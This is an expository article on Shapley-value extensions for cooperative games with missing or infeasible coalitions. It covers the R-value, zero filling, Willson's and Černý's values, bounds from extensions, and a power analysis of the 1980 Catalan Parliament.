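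The R-value is also the Shapley value of a complete game in which the worth of any coalition S, feasible or not, is the sum of the dividends of the feasible coalitions inside it. For {1,3} this gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the family is union stable, each feasible coalition inside S lies in exactly one of the largest feasible coalitions inside S, called its components, so the sum of the dividends equals the sum of the components' worths. The R-value therefore equals Myerson's value on all graphs and conference structures.

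Algaba and colleagues give an example with four players in which only the coalitions {1}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4} are feasible, and each is worth one less than its number of members. No graph produces this family, because any three connected players include a connected pair, and no pair is feasible here. The dividends are 0, 2, 2 and −1, respectively. Each dividend is split equally among its coalition's members, so players 1 and 4 each get 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, and players 2 and 3 each get 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/4 = 13/12.

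### When the coalition of all players is missing

Efficiency normally requires the payoffs to add up to v(N), but v(N) is undefined when some players are incompatible. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López instead require the payoffs to add up to the sum of the dividends of all feasible coalitions, which equals v(N) whenever the coalition of all players is feasible.

If each player in the earlier example with incompatible players earns 1 alone and each feasible pair earns 4, then each pair has a dividend of 2 and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7. Player 1 gets 3 and the others get 2 each. Adding the worths of the two pairs would have given 8, because it counts what player 1 earns alone twice.

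The players can collect 7 only if player 1 can carry out both joint projects, perhaps one after the other. If player 1 has to choose a partner, the players can earn at most 5, with 4 going to the pair and 1 to the player left out, so the rule pays out 2 more than they earn. The rule therefore suits separate agreements that can run side by side better than a choice between rival governments or teams.

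The correction for double counting also requires the overlap to be feasible. Suppose player 1 cannot act alone. Then {1} has no worth to subtract from the two pairs, and each pair's dividend rises to 3. The total becomes 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, so removing a coalition has increased the amount that the rule distributes.

### Fairness and balanced contributions

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López characterise the R-value in two ways, both comparing payoffs across different families of feasible coalitions. The first extends Myerson's component efficiency and fairness. A group of players connected through chains of overlapping feasible coalitions must share the sum of the dividends of the feasible coalitions within the group. If a feasible coalition becomes infeasible, all its members must gain or lose the same amount.

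The R-value is fair because deleting S changes only the dividends of S and the larger coalitions that contain it. Every member of S belongs to all of these coalitions and gets an equal share of each dividend, so their payoffs all change by the same amount. Myerson's induction, with feasible coalitions in place of links, shows that no other rule qualifies.

Other rules also satisfy fairness and efficiency. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López construct one that splits the whole worth of each coalition smaller than N equally among its members, then corrects the total by adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone. In the three-town game, the worths of the smaller coalitions add up to 11, so the rule subtracts 1/3 from each town's share and the payoffs are 8/3, 14/3 and 8/3. Component efficiency excludes this rule because, if {2,3} and {1,2,3} become infeasible as well, it gives town 3 only 1/3,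 although town 3 is cut off from the others and earns 1 alone.

The other characterisation combines efficiency with Myerson's balanced contributions, which requires that any two players lose equally from each other's withdrawal. Here, when a player withdraws, every coalition that contains that player is removed.

One can check this condition with a single number for each game, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 1989 and called the potential. For the R-value, it is the sum of d(S)/s over all feasible coalitions S, where s is the size of S. A withdrawal leaves the dividends of the remaining coalitions unchanged, so a player's payoff is the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. If P is the potential of the full game and a subscript shows who has left, i's loss from j's withdrawal is

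(P − P_i) − (P_j − P_ij) = P − P_i − P_j + P_ij

Exchanging i and j leaves this expression the same, so the two losses are equal. In the three-town game, the potential is 3 + 2/2 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 6. It falls to 3 without town 1 and to 2 without town 2, so their payoffs are 6 − 3 = 3 and 6 − 2 = 4.

Once the payoffs in games with one fewer player are known, balanced contributions determines the difference between any two players' payoffs, and efficiency then determines the payoffs themselves. By induction, only the R-value satisfies both conditions.

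Balanced contributions is a stronger condition than fairness. Under balanced contributions, the difference between the payoffs of two members i and j of S depends only on what each would get if the other withdrew. S cannot form after either withdrawal, so deleting S leaves the difference unchanged, as fairness requires. Fairness applies only to players who share a feasible coalition, so it has to be combined with component efficiency, whereas balanced contributions applies to every pair and requires only efficiency for the whole game.

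### Axioms for a fixed family

These comparisons make sense if the set of feasible coalitions can change. They are less natural when the restriction is permanent, which is why Albizuri and colleagues regard fairness as a complex requirement. They also object that the new component efficiency refers to dividends, which the axioms were supposed to justify. Their own axioms apply to one fixed family, which must include the coalition of all players.

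The carrier axiom replaces efficiency and the null player axiom. A carrier is a feasible coalition M whose members account for everything produced in the game. This means that every feasible coalition S must meet one of two conditions. If the part of S inside M is feasible, it must have the same worth as S. If that part is not feasible, S and all feasible coalitions inside S must have worth zero. The axiom requires the members of M to share exactly v(M). The coalition of all players is always a carrier, so efficiency follows.

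Symmetric partnership replaces symmetry and requires partners to get equal payoffs. A group P is a partnership if no part of it achieves anything without the rest. This condition applies to every feasible coalition S that lacks at least one member of P. If the coalition left after removing P's members from S is feasible, its worth must equal that of S. If it is not feasible, S and all feasible coalitions inside S must again have worth zero.

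In the earlier example, two producers can work together only through player 2. Only the coalition of all three has a positive worth, 6, so the three players are partners and the axioms give each of them 2. Player 2 adds nothing to any coalition where the contribution is defined, but the carrier axiom does not reduce player 2's payoff to zero, because {1,3} is not feasible and so cannot be a carrier.

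With additivity, the two axioms determine every payoff. In the unanimity game of a feasible coalition T, T is a carrier, so its members get 1 in total, and it is also a partnership, so they share this equally. The players outside T get 0 in total and are also partners, so each gets 0. As in Shapley's proof, additivity then determines the payoffs in every other game on the family, and these payoffs are the R-value.

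Aguilera and colleagues also studied efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom without a symmetry condition, and on an arbitrary family many rules satisfy all three. Partnership is a weak form of symmetry, but the R-value also satisfies stronger forms. Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, calls two players symmetric if replacing one with the other never changes whether a coalition is feasible or what it is worth. Towns 1 and 3 are symmetric, but towns 1 and 2 are not, because replacing town 2 with town 1 in {2,3} gives the missing coalition {1,3}. The R-value always gives symmetric players the same payoff, since exchanging them changes no dividend.

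### Two conditions that force the construction

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López also give a more direct argument for setting missing dividends to zero. They start from two conditions:

- Independence of irrelevant coalitions: payoffs depend only on the worths of feasible coalitions.
- Inessential coalition out: if a feasible coalition has a dividend of zero, making it infeasible does not change anyone's payoff.

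Suppose that a rule satisfies both and gives the Shapley value when every coalition is feasible. In the three-town game, let {1,3} be feasible with a worth of 2. The Shapley payoffs are 3, 4 and 3. The dividend of {1,3} is zero, so these payoffs must stay the same when the coalition becomes infeasible. Its worth is then irrelevant, so the payoffs are 3, 4 and 3 whatever worth {1,3} had been assigned.

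The same argument works for every family of coalitions. One fills in the missing worths so that all missing dividends are zero, then deletes the missing coalitions one by one. The argument also works for values other than Shapley's, so anyone who accepts both conditions and wants to extend another rule for complete games must apply that rule to the same filled-in game.

Independence is hard to reject if the missing coalitions really cannot form. The other condition is more open to dispute because it treats permission to form a coalition as worthless if the members gain nothing by forming it. Someone who thinks that how players come together should affect their payoffs could disagree, and the rival value based on feasible orders violates the condition.

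### A coalition can hurt its members by becoming feasible

In a superadditive game on a graph, a new link never hurts the two players it connects. Algaba and colleagues extend this result to union stable families. Adding a coalition never hurts its members if the game is superadditive, single players are worth zero, and the coalition is not the union of two smaller overlapping ones. On other families, this can fail for the R-value.

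Calvo and Gutiérrez-López give a five-player example in which the feasible coalitions are {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,5} and all five players. To add numbers, suppose player 1 is worth 0 alone, {1,2} is worth 30, each three-player coalition is worth 60, and all five players together are worth 150. Every feasible coalition except {1} then has a dividend of 30. Players 1 and 2 each get 15 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 6 = 51, and the other three each get 10 + 6 = 16.

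If {1,2} becomes infeasible, the three-player coalitions have dividends of 60 each, and the coalition of all five has a dividend of −30. Players 1 and 2 now get 54 each and the others get 14 each, so players 1 and 2 are better off if they cannot form a coalition of their own.

When {1,2} is missing, the 30 that its members produce is counted in the dividends of all three larger coalitions, which adds up to 90. The dividend of the five players must then fall by 60 to correct the total. Players 1 and 2 receive two thirds of the 90 but bear only two fifths of the correction, so together they get 36, compared with 30 when {1,2} is feasible. Each of them therefore loses 3, a tenth of the dividend of {1,2}, when that coalition becomes feasible. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López print a sixth, but a tenth is correct for the family they list.

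The loss comes from which larger coalitions are feasible, not from any conflict between the players, since none of the dividends is negative when {1,2} is feasible. A player who could influence the rules might try to have a productive coalition banned, but there is no simple formula for when this would benefit that player.

### The Catalan Parliament of 1980

Albizuri and colleagues used the R-value to measure power in the Catalan Parliament after the 1980 election. The parliament had 135 seats, so 68 made a majority. A coalition has worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. Additivity is of little use here, because adding two such games can give a coalition a worth of 2, so Albizuri and colleagues replace it with a transfer axiom. Two voting games can be combined into a third, in which a coalition wins if it wins in either, and a fourth, in which it wins only if it wins in both. Under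 the axiom, a player's payoffs in the two new games must have the same sum as in the original two. The R-value is again the only value that satisfies this axiom together with the carrier and partnership axioms.

If every coalition can form, five are minimal winning coalitions, meaning that each would lose its majority if any one member left. They are CiU with PSC, CiU with PSUC, CiU with CC and ERC, PSC with PSUC and ERC, and PSC with PSUC and CC.

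Albizuri and colleagues then ruled out coalitions that joined distant parties without an intermediate one. The communist PSUC could take part only alongside PSC or ERC, which excluded these coalitions:

- CiU and PSUC
- PSUC and CC
- CiU, PSUC and CC

CC, on the right, could take part only alongside CiU, which excluded five more:

- PSC and CC
- CC and ERC
- PSC, PSUC and CC
- PSC, CC and ERC
- PSC, PSUC, CC and ERC

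Only four of these eight coalitions would have had a majority. Excluding the losing ones makes no difference, because their dividends are zero anyway. Four minimal winning coalitions remain: CiU with PSC, CiU with PSUC and ERC, CiU with CC and ERC, and PSC with PSUC and ERC.

| Party | Position | Seats | Shapley value, all coalitions feasible | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiU | Centre-right, nationalist | 43 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
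| PSC | Centre-left | 33 | 0.233 | 0.283 |
| PSUC | Communist | 25 | 0.233 | 0.117 |
| CC | Centre-right, allied with Spain's governing party | 18 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| ERC | Moderate centre-left, nationalist | 14 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| PSA | Radical left | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The R-values in this table follow from the list of coalitions. The published table assigns the figures for PSUC, CC and ERC to the wrong parties, but the accompanying discussion matches the corrected order.

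ERC's power changes the most, tripling although ERC has fewer seats than PSUC or CC. Each of the four minimal winning coalitions has a dividend of 1, and ERC belongs to the three that have three members, which gives it 3 × 1/3 = 1. Three four-party coalitions have dividends of −2, −1 and −1. ERC belongs to all of them and loses 4 × 1/4 = 1. It also gets a fifth of the five-party coalition's dividend of 1, so its total is 0.2. PSUC loses half of its power because it and CiU, with exactly 68 seats between them, can no longer govern without a third party.

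PSA is a null player when every coalition can form. Albizuri and colleagues note that a null player can gain influence under a restriction if its presence makes an infeasible coalition feasible. This does not happen here because they exclude PSA from all coalitions.

Carreras and Owen studied the same parliament in 1988 and accounted for ideology by assuming that some parties had already formed a bloc. With CiU and CC as a bloc in coalition with ERC, their index gives ERC 1/3, CiU 1/2 and CC 1/6. Unlike the R-value, which describes power before any party has chosen partners, these figures describe power inside a government that has already formed.

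The R-value results depend on treating unlikely coalitions as impossible. A pact between CiU and the communists might have been unlikely but feasible, and the model can only treat a coalition as feasible or infeasible. It also treats the coalition of all five parties, which includes both ends of the political spectrum, as feasible and gives it a positive dividend.

### Replacing a missing coalition with another one

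The substitute subcoalitions of Derks and Peters suit cases where some players need permission to act. For example, if a worker may act only with a supervisor's permission, a group that contains the worker but not the supervisor has the same worth as that group without the worker.

Because their assignment is monotonic and every substitute is its own substitute, the union of any two feasible coalitions is feasible, even if they share no members. The substitute for any coalition is then its largest feasible subcoalition. For such families, Calvo and Gutiérrez-López show that the worth of the largest feasible subcoalition equals the sum of the feasible dividends inside the coalition. The method of Derks and Peters therefore gives the same payoffs as the R-value wherever it applies, but it applies to far fewer families and excludes the three-town game. Derks and Peters's axioms have the advantage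 of determining the restriction as well as the payoffs.

*Cooperative games on intersection closed systems and the Shapley value* (Béal, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2018) gives a missing coalition the worth of the smallest feasible coalition that contains it. This is well defined if the intersection of any two feasible coalitions is feasible. The smallest feasible coalition containing towns 1 and 3 is the coalition of all three towns, so {1,3} gets a worth of 10. Town 2 then adds nothing when it arrives last, and the payoffs are 13/3, 4/3 and 13/3.

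### Zero dividends for unobserved coalitions

The case for zero dividends is weaker when a coalition could form but nobody has observed it. Černý (2025) argues in *A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* that if dividends cannot be negative, using the R-value means assuming the "most pessimistic scenario" for the unobserved coalition.

In the three-town game, we know only that the dividends of {1,3} and {1,2,3} add up to 3. Černý calls such coalitions indistinguishable, because they affect the same known worths, and proposes to give them equal dividends, here 1.5 each. The outer towns then get 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.25 each, and town 2 gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. These payoffs are also the average of the Shapley values over all completions of the game with no negative dividends, if every such completion is equally likely.

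This rule does not always give a unique answer. It does whenever the family includes the coalition of all players and is closed under intersection, but only about 14% of the four-player families that include that coalition are closed under intersection. Some other families also give a unique answer, and Černý found one for about 72% of a random sample of six-player families. The R-value, by contrast, is unique on every family.

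Černý's rule also violates fairness, balanced contributions and symmetric partnership. If the worth of {1,2} is unknown as well, the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are indistinguishable and share 5, which gives town 1 a payoff of 29/9 and town 2 61/18. Learning that {1,2} is worth 4 raises town 1's payoff by 1/36 and town 2's by 1/9, but fairness requires equal changes.

This is a serious fault if {1,2} has just become able to form, because the two towns should then gain equally from their new cooperation. But if the towns could cooperate all along and someone has only now measured the result, there is no new gain to share. The new figure corrects an estimate, which can reasonably affect the two towns by different amounts.

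## Giving missing coalitions a worth of zero, and other ways to fill the gap

The methods so far derive a missing worth from the worths of other coalitions. Zero filling is simpler. It sets every missing worth to 0 and applies the ordinary Shapley formula. In the three-town game, x = 0 gives towns 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 8/3, 14/3 and 8/3, which sum to 10. Town 2 gets 2/3 more than under the Myerson value, and each of its neighbours gets 1/3 less.

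A missing coalition that is given a worth of zero still enters the formula, unlike one that is left out. When town 1 arrives after town 3, its contribution in the filled game is −1, because town 3 alone is worth 1 and the pair is worth 0. When town 2 arrives last, it gets credit for the full 10, including the 2 that its neighbours could have earned separately.

### What the axioms say about the original game

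The filled game is complete, so its Shapley value satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. Some of them also hold for the original game. The payoffs add up to v(N) if that worth is given. Additivity holds because filling two games and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then filling the sum. Two players get equal payoffs if swapping them changes neither the support nor any given worth, as with towns 1 and 3.

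If missing coalitions are given a worth of zero, the Shapley value can pay a player whose defined marginal contributions are all zero, so the null player axiom does not carry over. Suppose towns 1 and 3 each earn 1 whoever they cooperate with, and town 2 earns nothing. Both neighbouring pairs are then worth 1, all three towns together are worth 2, and every defined marginal contribution of town 2 is zero. But the missing pair of towns 1 and 3 is given a worth of zero, so town 2 adds 2 when it arrives last. Each town gets 2/3, which is less than towns 1 and 3 would each earn alone. Myerson's value also pays some players whose defined contributions are all zero, but only if others need them as a connection. Here nobody needs town 2, so the Myerson payoffs are 1, 0 and 1.

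Zero filling satisfies Myerson's fairness axiom. Removing a link disconnects only coalitions that contain both of its ends, and lowering such a coalition's worth to zero changes all its members' payoffs equally. But zero filling violates component efficiency. If the three towns lose link 2–3, the pair {2,3} and the coalition of all three also become disconnected and get a worth of zero, so the payoffs become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. Towns 2 and 3 each lose 4, as fairness requires, but town 3 must pay 4/3 although it could earn 1 alone.

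### Covariance

Suppose a player adds a fixed sum to the worth of every coalition it joins. Covariance requires the player's payoff to rise by that sum and all other payoffs to stay the same. The Shapley value has this property in complete games but loses it when missing coalitions are given a worth of zero.

Subtracting 1 per town from the given worths of the three-town game leaves 0 for each single town, 2 for each neighbouring pair and 7 for all three. Under covariance, each payoff should fall by 1, to 5/3, 11/3 and 5/3. Zero filling gives 2, 3 and 2 instead, because it keeps the worth of {1,3} at 0 when that worth should have fallen by 2. Towns 1 and 3 therefore each get 1/3 too much, and town 2 gets 2/3 too little.

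The error grows with the fixed sums. If each town brings a sum a to this reduced game, zero filling gives 2 + 2a/3 to each outer town and 3 + 5a/3 to town 2. Once a exceeds 6, the outer towns get less than they would earn alone, although cooperation still produces a gain of 7.

Housman gives a practical reason for wanting covariance. A cost-sharing problem can be written in terms of costs or savings, and the choice should not affect anyone's bill. Suppose a water system costs 6 for one town, 8 for two neighbours and 9 for all three, but towns 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so their joint cost is missing. Each neighbouring pair then saves 4, and the three towns together save 9. Setting the missing saving to zero gives towns 1, 2 and 3 bills of 11/3, 5/3 and 11/3, while setting the missing cost to zero gives them 5/3, 17/3 and 5/3. Town 2's bill is more than three times as high in the second case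 because a cost of zero means that towns 1 and 3 would pay nothing without town 2, whereas a saving of zero means that they would pay 12.

Hellman and Peretz (2018), in *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, reject zero filling for this reason and call the choice of zero "rather arbitrary and unjustified". They also consider assigning a very large cost to each impossible coalition. The Shapley formula averages over all coalitions, so this cost enters the payoffs. Suppose three organisations on a line need two links that cost 6 each. A single organisation costs nothing to connect, two neighbours cost 6 and all three cost 12. If the impossible coalition {1,3} is given a cost of M, the outer organisations owe 3 + M/6 each and the middle one owes 6 − M/3. With M = 600, the outer two pay 103 each and the middle one receives 194, for a network that costs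 12. As M grows, the real costs of the links become negligible compared with the payments. Hellman and Peretz instead leave the worths of impossible coalitions undefined and consider only orders of arrival that avoid them.

Their objection does not apply to every way of filling in a missing worth. If each player brings an extra fixed sum, the component sum for a missing coalition rises by exactly the total its members bring, so Myerson's value satisfies covariance. The R-value does too if each player's own worth is given, because a player's fixed sum then changes only that player's own dividend.

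One can also repair zero filling by subtracting the members' own worths from each coalition's worth, filling the gaps with zero, and then adding each player's own worth back to their payoff. This gives a missing coalition the sum of what its members earn alone. In the three-town game it yields the Myerson payoffs, 3, 4 and 3, but the two methods differ in larger games. With a fourth town at the end of the line, also worth 1, the coalition {1,2,4} is missing. Its component sum is 4 + 1 = 5, but the repaired method gives it only 3, which leaves out what towns 1 and 2 gain by cooperating.

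### Willson's value when whole sizes are unknown

Willson's *A value for partially defined cooperative games* concerns games in which the worths of all coalitions of a given size are either known or unknown. His value starts from another form of the Shapley formula. For each size m, it compares two averages:

payoff of i = (1/n) × the sum over all sizes m of (the average worth of the coalitions of size m that contain i − the average worth of those that do not)

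When m = n, no coalition leaves out i, so the second average counts as zero. Willson keeps the terms for the known sizes and omits the others.

Albizuri and colleagues describe this as zero filling and say that the zeros are "not well justified". Filling with zero gives the same payoffs, but so does filling with any other number, because if all coalitions of some size smaller than n have the same worth c, both averages equal c and their difference is zero. Housman notes that the constant can even differ between unknown sizes.

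The criticism that zero is arbitrary therefore does not apply when every coalition of a given size is missing, because any single worth assigned to all of them would cancel out of the payoffs. This does not justify zero filling in the three-town game, where {1,3} is the only missing pair and changing its worth while the other pairs stay at 4 changes the payoffs.

Even when the worths of all coalitions of a given size are unknown, filling them with the same number assumes that a player's presence makes no difference to them on average. This assumption is badly wrong in Housman's six-player game, where superadditivity determines all the unknown worths. Coalitions of three are worth 90 with player 1 and 30 without. Coalitions of four are worth 102 on average with player 1 and 36 without. Willson's value omits these differences of 60 and 66. Each has a weight of 1/6, so the omission lowers player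 1's payoff by 21, from the correct 62 to 41.

A weaker assumption than superadditivity also rules out 41 for player 1. It requires only that a player who joins a coalition always adds at least what that player earns alone. Housman shows that each unknown coalition is then worth at least 90 if it contains player 1 and at most 60 if it does not. Each omitted difference is therefore at least 30, so player 1 must get at least 51.

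Willson justifies his value as the only rule that is linear, symmetric and monotone, which is the main theorem of *A value for partially defined cooperative games*. Housman states monotonicity in terms of jumps between known sizes. A jump for player i is the change in worth from a known coalition without i to a larger known coalition with i, where no known size lies in between. If each of a player's jumps is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payoff must be at least as large too.

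Such jumps can credit a player with what several newcomers do together. In one of Housman's examples, only the worths of single players and of the coalition of all players are known. Suppose there are four players, where player 1 alone is worth 1, each of the others alone is worth 0, and all four together are worth 1. Willson's value gives player 1 only 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, although player 1 could produce the full worth of 1 alone.

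This result follows from monotonicity. In a second game, each player alone is worth 1 and all four together are worth 2. Player 1's jumps are the same in both games, 1 from the empty group and 1 from any other single player to the coalition of all four. Player 1 must therefore get the same payoff in both games, and by symmetry that payoff is 1/2 in the second.

Under covariance, player 1 would get the full 1 in the first game. Housman proves that, when the worths of single players are known, Willson's value satisfies covariance only if all other worths are known too. This is because a player who brings a fixed sum b to every coalition they join raises the difference between the two averages in the formula by b only at each known size. The player therefore gets b times the number of known sizes, divided by n, which is 2/4 in the example.

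Housman proposes first giving each player its own worth, then applying Willson's formula to what remains. This restores covariance but loses monotonicity. Housman thinks the trade is a good one, because the two games above hardly seem equivalent from player 1's point of view. The rule still ignores what a player contributes to coalitions of the sizes whose worths are unknown. In the six-player game, every player alone is worth 0, so player 1 still gets 41.

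### Unknown worths as ranges

If a missing coalition could form, one can ask which worths are consistent with what is known. An extension of an incomplete game is a complete game that agrees with it on every given worth. Without further conditions an unknown worth could be anything, so researchers restrict extensions to a class of games. Besides superadditive games, *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* describes three common classes:

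- In a monotone game, a larger coalition is never worth less than a smaller one inside it.
- In a convex game, a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows.
- In a positive game, no dividend is negative.

Every positive game is convex, and every convex game is superadditive. For the three towns, each class restricts the worth of {1,3} to a range, which in turn restricts the payoffs to a range.

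| Class of extensions | Worth of {1,3} | Towns 1 and 3, each | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 1 to 10 | 17/6 to 13/3 | 13/3 to 4/3 |
| Superadditive | 2 to 9 | 3 to 25/6 | 4 to 5/3 |
| Convex | 2 to 7 | 3 to 23/6 | 4 to 7/3 |
| Positive | 2 to 5 | 3 to 7/2 | 4 to 3 |

Zero lies outside all four ranges, so town 2 gets more under zero filling than in any of these extensions. Myerson's component sum, 2, is at the lower end of the last three ranges.

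The payoffs in a row depend on one another, so the towns cannot all receive their highest payoffs at once. In the superadditive case, the three towns' highest payoffs add up to 37/3, but the towns have only 10 to share.

Averaging over the possible extensions does not settle which town gets the most, because the result depends on the class of extensions. Černý's value, the average over the positive extensions, gives town 2 the most. If every superadditive extension is equally likely, the expected worth of {1,3} is 5.5 and town 2 gets the least, 17/6, while each neighbour gets 43/12. Anyone using Černý's average therefore needs a reason to believe that dividends cannot be negative, a much stronger assumption than superadditivity. Bok and Černý studied an average over another class in *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021).

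Černý also uses extensions to compare three ways of filling gaps when the support is closed under intersection. The R-value and his own value are Shapley values of positive extensions whenever a positive extension exists. The third method gives a missing coalition the worth of the smallest feasible coalition that contains it, which in general yields only a monotone extension. The three methods give {1,3} worths of 2, 3.5 and 10. In random three-player games, the R-value and Černý's value were on average closer to each other than to the third value for every support closed under intersection.

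### Bounds with several unknown worths

Interest in incomplete games revived more than two decades after Willson's paper. According to *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*, Inuiguchi and Masuya began with superadditive extensions, and Bok and colleagues then studied convex and positive ones.

*Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (2024) places all superadditive extensions between a lower game and an upper game, which limit the worth of every coalition. When more than one worth is missing, a choice within these limits may not be superadditive. Suppose four players are worth 0 each and 10 together, and nothing else is known. Either {1,2} or {3,4} could be worth as much as 10, but not both, because superadditivity would then require all four players together to be worth at least 20.

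In this example, the lower game gives every pair and triple a worth of 0 and the upper game gives each of them 10. Since all coalitions of the same size have the same worth, both games give each player 2.5. The actual payoffs can still be very different. If every pair or triple with player 1 is worth 10 and every one without player 1 is worth 0, player 1 gets 7.5. If player 1 never adds anything, player 1 gets 0. Both cases are superadditive, so the Shapley values of the two bounding games are a poor guide to the range of possible payoffs.

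Positive extensions have bounded worths only if the worth of all players together, v(N), is known. *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* (2020) examines convex games in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size. If only v(N) is known, smaller coalitions can have arbitrarily low worths, but the Shapley value is still certain because all players are symmetric and each gets an equal share of v(N).

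Černý and Grabisch study a more structured gap, in which one player knows the worths of only the coalitions that include that player. A firm might be in this position if its competitors reveal their plans only to their partners. Each known dividend, calculated from the known worths alone, is then the sum of two real ones. For example, if town 2 is the informed player, the known dividend of {1,2} is 4 − 1 = 3, which is the sum of the real dividends of {1} and {1,2}. Town 2 cannot tell how much belongs to each.

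In the positive case, each known dividend can be split into any two non-negative parts. Černý and Grabisch show that in the extreme extensions, each known dividend goes entirely to one of the two coalitions. For town 2, the known dividends are 1 alone, 3 with either neighbour and 3 with both. Town 2 gets only its own 1 if the neighbours could produce all their dividends without it, and 1 + 3/2 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 5 if they could produce nothing without it. Its payoff could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 5, even though the worth of every coalition that includes it is known.

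### When to stop paying to learn worths

An observation can narrow these ranges, but it may cost the players more than they gain from it. Masuya proposes a stopping rule for players who pay to learn the worths of all pairs, then of all triples, and so on. After each stage, they stop if the best coalition of the size just examined is worth at least as much as the total that remains. Otherwise they continue to the next size, until none is left to examine.

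In Masuya's four-player example, the best single player is worth 8, less than the total of 25, so the players examine the pairs. The best pair is worth 15, less than the remaining 24, so they also examine the triples. The best triple is worth 20, which equals the remainder, so they stop.

| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any examination | 10.75 | 6.75 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 25 |
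| After the pairs | 10.75 | 7.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 24 |
| After the triples | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

The last examination makes all four players worse off. If the information were free, it would move 0.25 from each of the first three players to player 4, who would gain 0.75. But each player also bears 1 of the cost of 4, so all four would prefer to stop after the pairs.

In Masuya's model, a third party who wants a fair division decides when to stop examining coalitions, using a rule that favours learning as much as possible. One of the rule's axioms applies when all coalitions smaller than the size just examined are worth zero. It requires the examination to continue if a player has added nothing to any examined coalition but still receives a positive payoff. None of the axioms involves weighing the improvement in fairness against its cost. Masuya notes that other stopping rules are possible,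 including one that never examines anything and gives each player its own worth plus an equal share of the rest.

The players may also disagree about whether to pay to learn a missing worth. Suppose that {1,3} could form, the game is superadditive and the three towns currently use the component sum of 2 as the worth of {1,3}. A study would reveal the true worth x at a cost of 1, shared equally. Each outer town would gain (x − 2)/6 from the correction and pay 1/3, so it would benefit overall only if x is greater than 4. Town 2 would lose (x − 2)/3 and also pay 1/3, so it has no reason to agree to the study.

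## Dropping missing coalitions and rescaling the weights

Each method so far fills in a missing worth, either directly or through dividends. We can instead drop the terms of the Shapley formula that need a missing worth. The remaining weights add up to less than 1, so we divide each of them by their sum to get the rescaled value.

Let p(C) = c!(n − c − 1)!/n! be the ordinary Shapley weight of a coalition C that player i might join. Player i's own support is the set of coalitions that the formula still counts i as joining, and K(i) is the sum of their weights. Then

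rescaled payoff of i = Σ p(C)/K(i) × (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)), summed over all C in i's support

*A Model-Based Restricted Shapley Value* (Cefis, Metulini and Carpita, 2026) uses this formula to rate footballers. In the three-town game, the formula gives town 1 the following weights.

| Coalition that town 1 joins | Contribution | Shapley weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
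| {2} | 3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| {3} | undefined | 1/6 | none |
| {2,3} | 6 | 1/3 | 2/5 |

With the original weights, town 1's three defined terms add up to 17/6. Dividing by their total weight, 5/6, gives town 1 a payoff of 3.4, and town 3 gets the same. Town 2 loses the term for {1,3}, which has a weight of 1/3. Its other terms add up to 4/3, and dividing by their total weight, 2/3, gives 2. The payoffs total 7 without rescaling and 8.8 with it, both less than the 10 that the towns can earn.

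Zero filling keeps every term and sets the missing worth to zero, whereas dropping a term has the same effect as setting the player's missing contribution to zero. Rescaling has the same effect as setting that contribution to the weighted average of the player's other contributions. For town 1 this average is 3.4, which would make {1,3} worth 4.4. For town 2 it is 2, which would make {1,3} worth 8. Rescaling never assigns a worth to {1,3}, but it gives the same payoffs as the ordinary formula would if the worth of {1,3} depended on the player.

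Rescaling restores covariance, which zero filling violates. If a player adds a fixed sum to every coalition it joins, each of its defined contributions rises by that sum, and so does their average. Without rescaling, an extra 1 would raise town 1's payoff by only 5/6.

### A separate condition for each player

The rescaled weights are conditional probabilities. Let the players arrive in a uniformly random order, and let A be the group that arrives before player i. The probability that A is exactly C is p(C). Since A cannot be two different coalitions at once, the probability that A belongs to i's support is the sum of these numbers, K(i). For any C in the support, the definition of conditional probability then gives

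Pr(A = C, given that A is in i's support) = p(C)/K(i)

This is the rescaled weight, so a player's rescaled payoff is their expected contribution on arrival, given that the earlier arrivals form a coalition in the player's support.

The condition excludes different orders for different players. Town 1's contribution is undefined only in the order 3, 1, 2. In the other five orders it adds 1, 1, 3, 6 and 6, which average 3.4. Town 3's contribution is undefined only in the order 1, 3, 2. Town 2's is undefined in both of these orders, and its remaining contributions of 3, 1, 1 and 3 average 2. The condition therefore holds with probability 5/6 for each outer town and 2/3 for town 2. In the order 1, 3, 2, the calculation includes the 1 that town 1 adds on arrival but ignores what towns 3 and 2 add afterwards.

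No single probability distribution over orders can produce all three payoffs. In every order the contributions add up to 10, whatever {1,3} is worth, so averaging each player's contributions with the same probabilities would also give payoffs that add up to 10. Weber proved a general version of this, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates as a test for efficiency.

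### Two kinds of support

Two rules can define player i's support. The stricter rule, used in the calculations above, includes a coalition C only if the worths of both C and C with i are known. Hellman and Peretz use the same pairs to define a null player as one who adds nothing whenever both coalitions are feasible.

The other rule requires only C with i to have been observed, and it uses an estimate of v(C) if C is unobserved. This rule suits records of groups that acted together, if a model can predict how a group would have done without one of its members. Cefis and colleagues follow this rule.

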